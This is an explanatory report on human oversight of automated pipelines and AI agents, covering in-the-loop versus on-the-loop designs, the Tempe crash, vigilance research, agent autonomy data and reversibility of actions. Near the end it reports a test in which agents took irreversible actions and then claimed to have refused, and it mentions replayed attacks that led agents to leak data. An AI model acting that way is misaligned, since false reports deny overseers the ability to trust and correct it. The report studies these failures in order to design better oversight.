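# Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI systems: where people intervene in automated pipelines

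## Pipelines, loops and the roles people take

"Human in the loop" usually describes an automated system that cannot finish its work until a person acts. The person might approve a payment, correct a draft letter or decide whether a scan shows a tumour. Companies, hospitals and public offices use this arrangement when software does most of a job well but its remaining mistakes are serious. People also use the phrase loosely for almost any system that involves a person. This causes confusion because a clerk who must sign each payment and a clerk who glances at a dashboard once an hour do different jobs and will catch different mistakes.

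This report covers pipelines, which are sequences of automated steps from an input to an effect in the world. For example, a hypothetical company might receive invoices by email and use software to read each one, match it against a purchase order, decide whether to pay and send the money. The input is an email and the effect is money leaving a bank account. A person could intervene between any two of those steps, check the bank statement afterwards, or not be involved at all.

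Some pipelines use a model that returns one output. Given the text of an invoice, for example, it produces a supplier's name and an amount, and nothing happens until other software or a person uses them. An agent instead chooses and carries out several steps itself, using software tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more models and act in an environment. An invoice agent might look up the supplier, find that the account number has changed, email the supplier about it, update the record and then pay.

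The actions an agent takes to produce a result have effects that a check of the result can miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer. A command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the code the developer later inspects.

### Where the phrase comes from

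The loop in "human in the loop" was originally a feedback loop, which holds a machine on course by repeatedly measuring its position, comparing that with the intended position, and correcting the difference. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume for NASA subtitled "Man in the Loop", treated the pilot as one component of this loop. He described the pilot with an equation that included a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds and a term for whatever the rest of the equation didn't capture. Early aircraft were unstable without the pilot. Later the autopilot kept the aircraft steady, and the pilot's main role shifted, in Smith's words, to "that of a systems manager".

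Smith thought the hardest design question was how much the person should participate, and admitted that science had often not answered it. By convention, a pilot on board had authority to interrupt any automatic function. But a pilot can only take over a loop that he has been actively monitoring, and if he must follow it as closely as if he were essential, he may as well have an essential role. So pilots took on tasks that automatic systems could have done efficiently. Smith also noted that a person may need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to the system he is controlling, which is far too long in some emergencies. Both problems also arise when a person serves as the backup for an AI system.

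Engineers of Smith's time also tested control systems by putting trained people in simulated cockpits and asking for their judgement. Simulation specialists still use "human in the loop" for such exercises, from flight simulators to trials of new air traffic procedures. Because the person influences the outcome, nobody can reproduce a run exactly, unlike a run of a software-only simulation.

Military planners applied the phrase to a different loop, the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* (2009), which dealt with unmanned aircraft, predicted that by 2047 technology would shrink this cycle to microseconds or less and that humans would increasingly drop out of it. A slow pilot can still fly an aircraft in a feedback loop, though badly, but no person can act within a decision cycle of a few microseconds.

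Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, later described a halfway position in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. He wanted pilots to move from flying one aircraft each to being "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small, largely autonomous aircraft. A human would still decide on airstrikes. The same aircraft would then have a person on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing, which is a good reason to apply these labels to single steps rather than whole systems.

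Bonnie Docherty turned the vocabulary into a classification of weapons in a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch. Her three classes carry over to AI pipelines with little change:

- Human in the loop: the step does not happen until a person acts.
- Human on the loop: the system proceeds unless a watching person stops it.
- Human out of the loop: no person can affect the individual case before its effect.

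The first two differ in what a person's silence does, since it blocks the step in one and permits it in the other.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" has often referred to people who help build a model. Annotators label images, sometimes starting with the ones whose labels will improve the model most. Raters compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train the model on those preferences. No particular patient or supplier is waiting for this work to be done. This report instead covers people who act on live cases, including those who audit cases afterward.

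*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on a specific patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy over many cases and retraining the model. The two can overlap, because one correction can serve both purposes. A clerk who changes the amount on an invoice fixes that payment and may also create a training example for a later version of the model.

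A person placed at any point in a pipeline may still be unable to oversee it effectively. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as requiring people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, people must understand when to act and have enough control to do so. For example, a clerk who can veto a purchase order but cannot open it has the control to intervene but cannot tell when to use it.

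### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) offer a finer scale than these three positions, with ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that managed alone, so the study looked at systems in which a person gives instructions and watches while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. People now usually cite the levels as they appear in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases them and adds what each would mean for the invoice software.

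| Level | What the computer does | With invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk reads, decides and pays |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists everything the clerk could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows "pay" and "query" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends "pay" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It pays when the clerk clicks |
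| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It pays at five o'clock unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It pays and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | It pays and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | It pays and reports only what it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It pays and reports nothing |

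On this scale, the person is in the loop at level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the agent pays before anyone hears about it, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much the person is told. The scale therefore combines two questions, who acts and who finds out, which a designer may want to answer separately. An agent that pays without approval but reports every payment is much easier to audit than one that chooses what to report.

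A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the computer is doing. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level. The invoice company could automate the reading of invoices and the matching against purchase orders almost completely, keep the decision to pay at level 4, and let software send the bank instruction once the clerk has decided. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted their model to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that automation changes what people do and does not merely take work away from them.

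Some designers object to the ladder from "human does everything" to "computer does everything" because it implies that more automation always means less human control. But software that collects the contract, the delivery note and the supplier's payment history before a clerk looks at an invoice automates more of the work and also makes the clerk better able to reject the invoice. Dividing the work into four stages partly answers this objection, since the extra automation here is in the first two stages and the clerk still makes the decision.

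### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues start with what the user of an agent does. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they vary only the user's role and keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for an account of generative AI's economic impact in the United States since 2022.

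- Operator: the user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent share the planning and the work. The user might edit the agent's plan, keep the data analysis, hand over the reading, and take over the agent's part at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
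- Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it hits an obstacle it cannot clear, needs a password, or wants a signature for a consequential action.
- Observer: the agent does everything. The user can read its logs, and the only control is an emergency switch that stops all activity.

These roles do not correspond exactly to the three positions around the loop. An approver is in the loop only for actions that trigger a request and may see nothing of the rest, so the approver's oversight depends heavily on what triggers a request. Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. Their observer is on the loop, but to stop one bad payment she would have to stop every payment. Their "user" can also be another AI agent, so an agent at the approver level does not necessarily have a human approver.

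The argument that autonomy is separate from capability is mostly persuasive. A very capable agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy, and a calculator program that runs unsupervised in the background has a lot. But the way Feng and colleagues propose to measure autonomy weakens the separation. They would give an agent as much help as it needs to pass an accuracy threshold, then assign its autonomy level based on the least help that sufficed. A better model would need less help, so it would score as more autonomous even if the agent's design stayed the same. The procedure is useful for estimating how much autonomy an agent could handle, but it does not measure how much its developers have granted.

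*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's in-house agents by risk, already uses the scheme's five levels and ties higher ones to stricter governance. Wu and colleagues tried the roles as answer options while piloting a survey, but the developers who took part found them hard and slow to interpret, so the final questionnaire used a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. The pilot sessions involved only three people, so this is weak evidence.

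Still, the role names can be confusing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, describes several autonomy scales, including a 2023 one by Morris and colleagues. They use "consultant" for an AI that waits for a human to call on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use it for the human when the agent leads. A contract that specifies "consultant-level" autonomy could therefore mean either arrangement.

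### Measuring a reviewer

A person who checks an item and either stops it or lets it through can produce four outcomes.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| The item is wrong | Catch | Miss |
| The item is right | False alarm | Correct pass |

The catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful items that the reviewer stops (catches divided by catches plus misses). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops. Neither rate means much without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

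Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. It can cause a low catch rate, but so can too little review time or a screen that omits the fact that would have exposed the error. To attribute a low catch rate to automation bias, a researcher has to show that people do worse on the same cases with the recommendation than without it.

The figures in this example are made up. The invoice company's agent handles 2,000 invoices a day and pays 1% of them wrongly, losing $500 on each. That makes 20 bad payments and a loss of $10,000 a day. A human review takes 3 minutes, costs $2 and catches 80% of errors.

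Suppose clerks review every invoice before the agent pays it. The reviews take 100 hours of work a day and cost $4,000. They catch 16 of the 20 errors, which saves $8,000, and the other 4 errors cost $2,000. The company therefore spends $6,000 a day on reviews and remaining errors, compared with $10,000 on errors if there is no review.

Let *p* be the chance that an item is wrong, *k* the catch rate, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of a review. In general, reviewing an item pays for itself when *p* × *k* × *L* is greater than *c*. In this example, the expected saving is 0.01 × 0.8 × $500, or $4, and the review costs $2.

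This leaves out false alarms, so it makes the clerks look better than they are. If they wrongly held 2% of the sound invoices, that would be about 40 a day, more than twice the number of real errors they catch. Each would be paid late, which might annoy the supplier.

The margin is also narrow enough that review can lose money if the agent improves or the clerks catch fewer errors. If the agent paid only 0.4% of invoices wrongly, clerks with the same catch rate would still cost $4,000 a day but save only $3,200. At the original error rate, review breaks even when clerks catch 8 of the 20 errors, or 40%. If they stopped paying attention and caught only 5, they would save $2,500, and the company would do better to let the agent pay invoices without review.

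## How being in the loop differs from being on the loop

A person is in the loop if the system waits for her approval before taking a step, and on the loop if it goes ahead unless she objects in time. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. The two can look almost identical on a screen, where an invoice clerk might see a supplier, an amount and two buttons in either case. But if she goes home sick without responding, the level 5 payments wait in a queue, while the level 6 payments all go out at five o'clock.

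Both arrangements can include a timer, but they differ in what happens when it runs out. Temporal, which makes software for running long automated workflows, documents an example agent that proposes an action and pauses for approval if the action looks risky. If nobody answers before the time limit, the agent cancels the action. A person is therefore in the loop for risky actions, despite the time limit. The agent carries out all other actions without asking, so nobody is in the loop for those.

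### When a watching person has enough time

A person on the loop can prevent harm only if she is fast enough. Start a clock when the first sign of a problem appears somewhere she could see it. She notices the sign after a time *n*, takes a further time *d* to decide that something is wrong, and the process takes a time *s* to stop once she acts. It therefore stops at *n* + *d* + *s*. If the commit point comes at time *T* on the same clock, monitoring can prevent the harm only when

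*n* + *d* + *s* < *T*

Suppose the invoice software queues its payments and sends them to the bank at five o'clock, after which nobody can recall them. At two o'clock it flags an invoice because the supplier's account number has changed. The clerk checks the flags once an hour, and she needs 3 minutes to review an invoice and 1 minute to cancel a payment. At worst, she cancels the payment 64 minutes after the flag appears, with almost two hours to spare. She might be too late only for flags that appear after 3:56.

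Now suppose the software pays by instant transfer, which the bank completes in 10 seconds and will not reverse. Even if the clerk notices every flag immediately, the payment will go through before she finishes her 3-minute review, so she is out of the loop in practice despite having a cancel button.

Many arrangements fall between these two. If the software held each payment for 30 minutes, the clerk would have to look within the first 26 minutes to leave time to review and cancel it. If she looked once an hour, and flags were equally likely to appear at any moment, she would see 43% of them in time (26 out of 60) and miss the other 57%, however good her judgement was.

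A designer can also change the terms of the condition. An alarm shortens *n*, a screen with the right evidence shortens *d*, a well-built stop button shortens *s*, and a delay before payment lengthens *T*. None of these helps if the first sign appears after the commit point. For example, if the company discovers a fraud only when the real supplier asks where its money is, nobody watching the payments could have stopped the fraudulent one.

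### Four awkward cases

A 60-second veto window puts the clerk on the loop, because the payment goes out if she does nothing. The window is too short for a 3-minute review, so she can catch only obvious errors, such as an extra zero in the amount. If the company's 2,000 invoices were spread evenly over an eight-hour day, one would arrive about every 14 seconds, and she would have about four countdowns running at once. One remedy is a "hold" button that makes the payment wait for her decision, which puts her in the loop for that invoice.

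AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution* recommends such countdowns, modeled on Gmail's Undo Send, and argues that people often trust them more than confirmation boxes because they don't interrupt the work. This argument is reasonable for email, because someone who has just pressed "send" is already looking at the message and knows what it should say. But an agent can start a countdown while its user is in a meeting, and the grace period offers no protection if it ends before the user sees it.

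Notification with an undo button is harder to classify because the agent acts before the person is notified. The classification depends on which effect matters. If the agent updates a supplier's address and anyone can restore the old one that afternoon, the commit point has not yet passed, and the person is on the loop for the lasting effect. If the agent emails the supplier, the commit point has passed by the time the person is notified, and they can only send a follow-up apology.

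*Human intervention and review*, a software vendor's help page by Sam B., uses the term "supervised autonomy" for an arrangement in which the agent acts immediately and a person reviews its logged decisions later. The page offers a good test for using this arrangement, which is whether catching a mistake within 24 hours would be fast enough. But it also tells users to build the arrangement by placing a checkpoint just before the agent completes the action. If the agent has to wait there for a person, that person is in the loop rather than on it.

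Human-supervised weapons show that waiting for a person's approval is not always the cautious choice. A ship's gun, for example, might fire at any object it identifies as an incoming missile unless a sailor cancels. The sailor is on the loop. If the gun mistakes an airliner for a missile when it is 9 km away and approaching at 300 metres a second, and must fire before it comes within 3 km, she has 20 seconds to notice the alert, recognise the mistake and cancel. If the navy put her in the loop instead, the gun would fire only with her approval, so her silence would save the airliner but would also let a real missile hit the ship. Weapons policies set further conditions on what her judgement must involve, but under any of them she has the same 20 seconds, and whether she is in or on the loop still depends on what happens if she does nothing.

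An approver who accepts everything passes the silence test, because no payment leaves without her click. But she catches none of the day's 20 bad payments, so the company still loses $10,000 and also pays her wages. The silence test only shows who controls a step, so researchers have to measure separately, as a catch rate, how well that person uses the control.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. The official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds in enough detail to apply the time condition. (NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

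| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, so an attentive driver would now be likely to see her |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from the bottom of the centre console |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
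| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

From 44 mph, the car needed 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. An operator watching the road as the car left the curve would have had just under 2 seconds to notice the woman and brake. An operator who saw the woman as early as the radar detected her would have had 3.5 seconds. The time was short, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

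The actual operator could not stop the car in time, because she looked up with about a second left and the car needed twice that to stop. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her longest look down, earlier in the drive, lasted 26.5 seconds.

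The operator was on the loop for driving, since the car kept going if she did nothing, but Uber had in effect put her in the loop for hard braking in an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so it programmed the one-second pause to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. If the software's limited braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually, and the operator would have to brake fully herself to lessen the impact. She had to do this within about a second, and the software did not alert her when the pause began.

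About 19 minutes before the crash, the software warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. This gives a rough idea of how fast she responded to a prompt. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact could not have helped her, and even one at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late for her to do much.

Software could have reacted in that time. The car Uber had modified came with Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, avoided her in 17 variations, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. Volvo was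 testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in separate track tests by the British firm Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model also either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for having no effective way to counter automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring by people who have come to rely on a machine. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely watched video from the camera facing the operator. The crash was partly due to the operator's misconduct, but the design also depended on her watching the road during a few particular seconds, on a route the fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

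### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left people to handle the rest. People then had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation made both jobs harder.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" draws on studies of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. These studies found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that a machine has to do the routine watching and sound an alarm. But then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people won't watch an alarm closely after it has worked for months. Making operators write down readings, the usual remedy,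 doesn't solve this because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge also argued that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task", and her argument applies directly to AI. Companies automate decisions because computers decide faster than people and weigh more factors, so a person can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if a company automated the decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which of them to accept.

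This argument is strongest when checking a decision takes as much skill as making it, but checking often takes less. A clerk who could never match 2,000 invoices a day can still see that a payment to a stationery supplier should not be $90,000. Bainbridge partly allowed for this, since she thought designers could make a computer decide by methods and at a pace people can follow, even if this was technically less efficient.

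Taking over is also slow because the person needs to know the current state of the process. Someone who controls it by hand builds up this knowledge over time. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching lacks much of this knowledge, so she has to act on little information or spend time catching up. Researchers call the resulting drop in performance the out-of-the-loop problem. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, states in a design standard that people cannot sustain awareness of a system passively and that less involvement may lengthen their response in an emergency. In the longer term, a person who only watches may also lose the skill to do the job by hand.

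Boredom lengthens *n*, and the missing picture lengthens *d*. Automation can also shorten *T* by delaying the first visible sign of a fault. Bainbridge observed that a control system may keep correcting for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is out of control. For failures that unfold within a few seconds without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

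An experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), which NTSB cites, measured how poorly people can monitor automation. Forty people took part in two versions of the study, and each completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. In the main version, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. Participants were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. For some people, the system's reliability stayed at either a high or a low level throughout. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

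When people had other tasks besides watching the gauges, they caught about 82% of the faults the automation missed if its reliability kept changing, and about 33% if its reliability stayed constant. This difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the missed faults in both cases.

That last result complicates Bainbridge's half-hour limit. These participants could monitor the automated task quite well for a whole session when they had nothing else to do, but they neglected it when other work competed for their attention. Most jobs involve such competing work. A clerk who monitors an agent while answering email may neglect the agent because it usually runs without help.

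*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments on the effects of increasing automation. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people with more of it performed worse and understood less of what was going on. These losses were most likely where automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. For the invoice company, this would favour software that gathers the contract and payment history over software that recommends payment.

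Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with some of the field's own critics that models of levels and stages may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. They want research to move from constrained laboratory tasks towards the problems designers face. The 82% and 33% are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a particular clerk would miss. The direction of the effect is better supported, because the NTSB cites similar findings from air traffic control and from investigations of aviation crashes and a ship's grounding.

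*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that the ironies remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable. This is to be expected, since faster systems leave people less time to intervene and more reliable ones give them less reason to keep watching.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows many people moving from being in the loop to being on the loop as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic analysed use of Claude Code, its own coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead have every action approved automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%.

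Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step, as new users do, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs redirecting. It argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

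The change of method seems real, but the data can't show whether it is safe. Anthropic did not measure how many harmful actions the agent attempted or how many of them users stopped, so nobody can calculate a catch rate for either group. An interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a harmful action. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed.

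Other explanations also fit the figures. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they dislike. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, and they may have differed from other users at the start. The automatic approval rate is a share of sessions and the interruption rate is a share of turns, so they do not show that the people who stopped approving each action were the ones who interrupted more.

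The time condition suggests that interruptions will work for only some errors. If an agent spends 20 minutes building the wrong feature, a user who checks halfway through can stop it and lose little. If it deletes a folder that has no backup, the command may finish before the user has read it. Supervising an agent is also easier in software, as Anthropic points out, because people can test and compare code before they release it. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, which a person watching may have very little time to interrupt.

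The agent sometimes stopped on its own to ask a question. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic reports these as comparisons, not as a share of turns. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

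Each such question puts the user back in the loop for that step, since the agent waits for an answer. It also spares her from having to monitor the agent, which people do badly. But this only works if the agent recognises when it should ask, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. An agent that is confident but wrong about which folder to delete has no reason to stop, and a user who has switched off approvals will discover the mistake only after the deletion.

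## Where in a pipeline a person can intervene

An intervention point is a place in a pipeline where a person can change what happens next. Intervention points differ in what the person can see and in what is lost if they say no. One is just before a run starts, when a user can protect a folder by removing the agent's permission to delete files. This works even if the user has turned off approvals, because it doesn't depend on the agent asking at the right time.

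Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice company a $500 bill that names a real supplier but gives a new account number. The agent matches the bill to a purchase order, puts the new number in the supplier's record, replies to the sender to confirm the change, and adds the payment to a queue that goes to the bank at five o'clock. The company could place a person at any of five points.

| Intervention point | What the person sees | What she can still change | What a "no" costs |
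|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before the run | The agent's tools and permissions | Anything the agent may do | No work, but the limit may also block sound invoices |
| Approval of the plan | The steps the agent proposes | Any of those steps | The time spent planning |
| Approval of one action | The old and new account numbers | This action and later ones | The work done so far |
| Release of the finished output | The day's payment queue | Whether the payment leaves | The whole run, plus the search for the faulty step |
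| Correction after the effect | A bank statement or a complaint | The supplier's record and future payments | $500, unless the company gets it back |

Limits set before a run need nobody's attention once it has started. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a guide to designing agents for regulated organisations, distinguishes removing a tool from "fencing" it, which keeps the tool available but restricts it to certain targets or values. The company could build a payment tool that refuses any account number added in the past week. The tool makes this check itself, so the payment fails even if the fraudster has fooled the model. But whoever sets the limit does so before seeing any invoices, and it would also delay payment to an honest supplier who has just changed banks.

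A plan shows the clerk what the agent intends to do with this invoice before it acts. The plan can't include what the agent will discover along the way, and "update supplier details, then pay" looks routine. A request to approve the single action can show the two account numbers side by side, which gives her a better reason to ask why they differ. At release, the $500 payment is one line among 2,000, and that line may not show that the agent changed the account that morning.

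### The commit point

The commit point is the step after which it is no longer practical to undo an effect. For the $500 payment, it comes when the queue goes to the bank. A person who reviews the payment after that can report an error but can't prevent it, so the company shouldn't count that review as a gate.

In the earlier example, reviewing invoices before payment costs $4,000 a day and saves $8,000. If the clerks review them the next morning, after payment, they find the same 16 errors, but the company saves only what it can recover. It would have to recover half of the $8,000 to cover the cost of the reviews. The late review might still help the company prevent future errors, which is the purpose of an audit.

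One run can have several effects, each with its own commit point. If a clerk rejects the $500 payment at release but leaves the new account number in the supplier's record, the payment for the real supplier's next invoice will go to the fraudster. Rejecting the whole run therefore also requires undoing the changes the agent has already made.

Designers can sometimes move the commit point. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the agent writes a draft and a separate step makes it final. The payment queue already works this way, but instant transfers would remove the draft stage. Safin and Balta also point out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it; a manager's signature, for example, does not make a bank transfer recallable.

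### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

A designer has to know which actions have commit points in order to place gates before those points. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what happens if the user later changes her mind.

| Class | Example | Cost of a late change |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Deleting it, usually cheap |
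| Compensable | Booking a ticket | A cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment | Nobody can fully satisfy the new request |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that leave the outside world unchanged, though the word usually describes an action that has no further effect when repeated. The scheme resembles the saga, a 1987 idea from database theory for long transactions, in which each step has a compensating step to run if a later one fails.

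A late change means compensating for actions the agent has already taken and abandoning some of its work. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't reduce the compensation, because it can't recall a settled payment either. This is true, but it follows from their definitions and so adds little. A better model may still make fewer payments that someone later wants to recall.

When a person gives a new instruction partway through a task, the system can abandon less work by keeping the steps that don't conflict with it. One method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, goes back to just before it, and replans from there. In 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, this produced results about as good as starting again, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps.

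Whether an action is reversible can be hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- Someone has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The agent's edit to the supplier's record meets the first two conditions if the company keeps old versions and lets the clerk restore them. It stops meeting the third when the agent confirms the change to the fraudster. An undo can also become less safe over time. In tests on files, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased work someone else had added since.

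A paper co-written by Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level reversibility scale. The draft labels put 62.1% of the tools in the safest class, which includes read-only tools, and 21.5% in the least reversible class, which includes anything that deliberately sends content to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft called exactly restorable, but he gave that rating to only two tools. With a co-author as the only reviewer, the comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, but it suggests that a company should check a tool's "reversible" label before relying on it.

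*POLAR* (2026) turns similar distinctions into a reversibility score from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse scores higher than one whose compensation only partly restores the original state, and an irreversible action scores 0. If an undo works only under some condition, it counts only while the condition holds. A payment that can be cancelled only while it is queued would therefore become irreversible once it is sent.

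Waghmare and Sufi stress that assessing whether an action can be reversed doesn't replace assessing its severity, since the action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. The invoice company could sort its actions by both reversibility and severity.

| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Editing an internal note: let the agent proceed | Changing an account number: hold payments to it until someone confirms |
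| Hard to undo | Asking a supplier for an order number: let the agent proceed and check a sample | Paying $40,000 to a new account: require approval |

The earlier rule for when a review pays for itself gives a similar answer. When the company can easily undo an action, an error costs roughly as much as fixing it. If that is $20, and the error rate and catch rate are still 1% and 80%, a review saves 16 cents on average and costs $2.

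### Fixed checkpoints and triggered pauses

Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to decide when the pipeline should pause. A checkpoint is a pause at a predetermined step, whatever the agent has produced. Escalation is a pause only under certain conditions, such as low confidence or contradictory inputs. Checkpoints make it easy for an auditor to see where a person reviewed the work. Escalation uses less of people's time, but something has to recognise the cases that need a person.

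One of Safin and Balta's examples is a public-sector organisation that used an agent to sort incoming documents and email each to the right department. In one design, an expert would confirm every item before the agent sent it. As the sorting software became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. This seems reasonable for internal mail, because a recipient can notice a misdirected document and pass it on. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either design, so the example illustrates the choice but doesn't show that it worked.

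Suppose the invoice company uses a rule that sends a clerk only the invoices with a changed account number or an unusual amount, and that it selects 200 of the day's 2,000 invoices, including 12 of the 20 with errors. Reviewing them costs $400, and the clerk catches 9.6 errors on average. The other 10.4 errors cost $5,200, bringing the daily total to $5,600. Reviewing every invoice cost $6,000, including losses from the 4 errors that got through. The rule is slightly cheaper but lets through more than twice as many bad payments, which the company might not accept if some of them were much larger than $500.

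Relying on an agent to stop itself before an irreversible action is risky. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise when not to act, found cases in which agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. A rule in the surrounding software can stop the agent instead.

Such a rule can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. Waghmare and Sufi tested one that, once an agent has read data, requires approval before it sends anything to an unapproved destination. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action involved. The rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18. The 11 extra pauses all depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have asked for approval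 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the actions.

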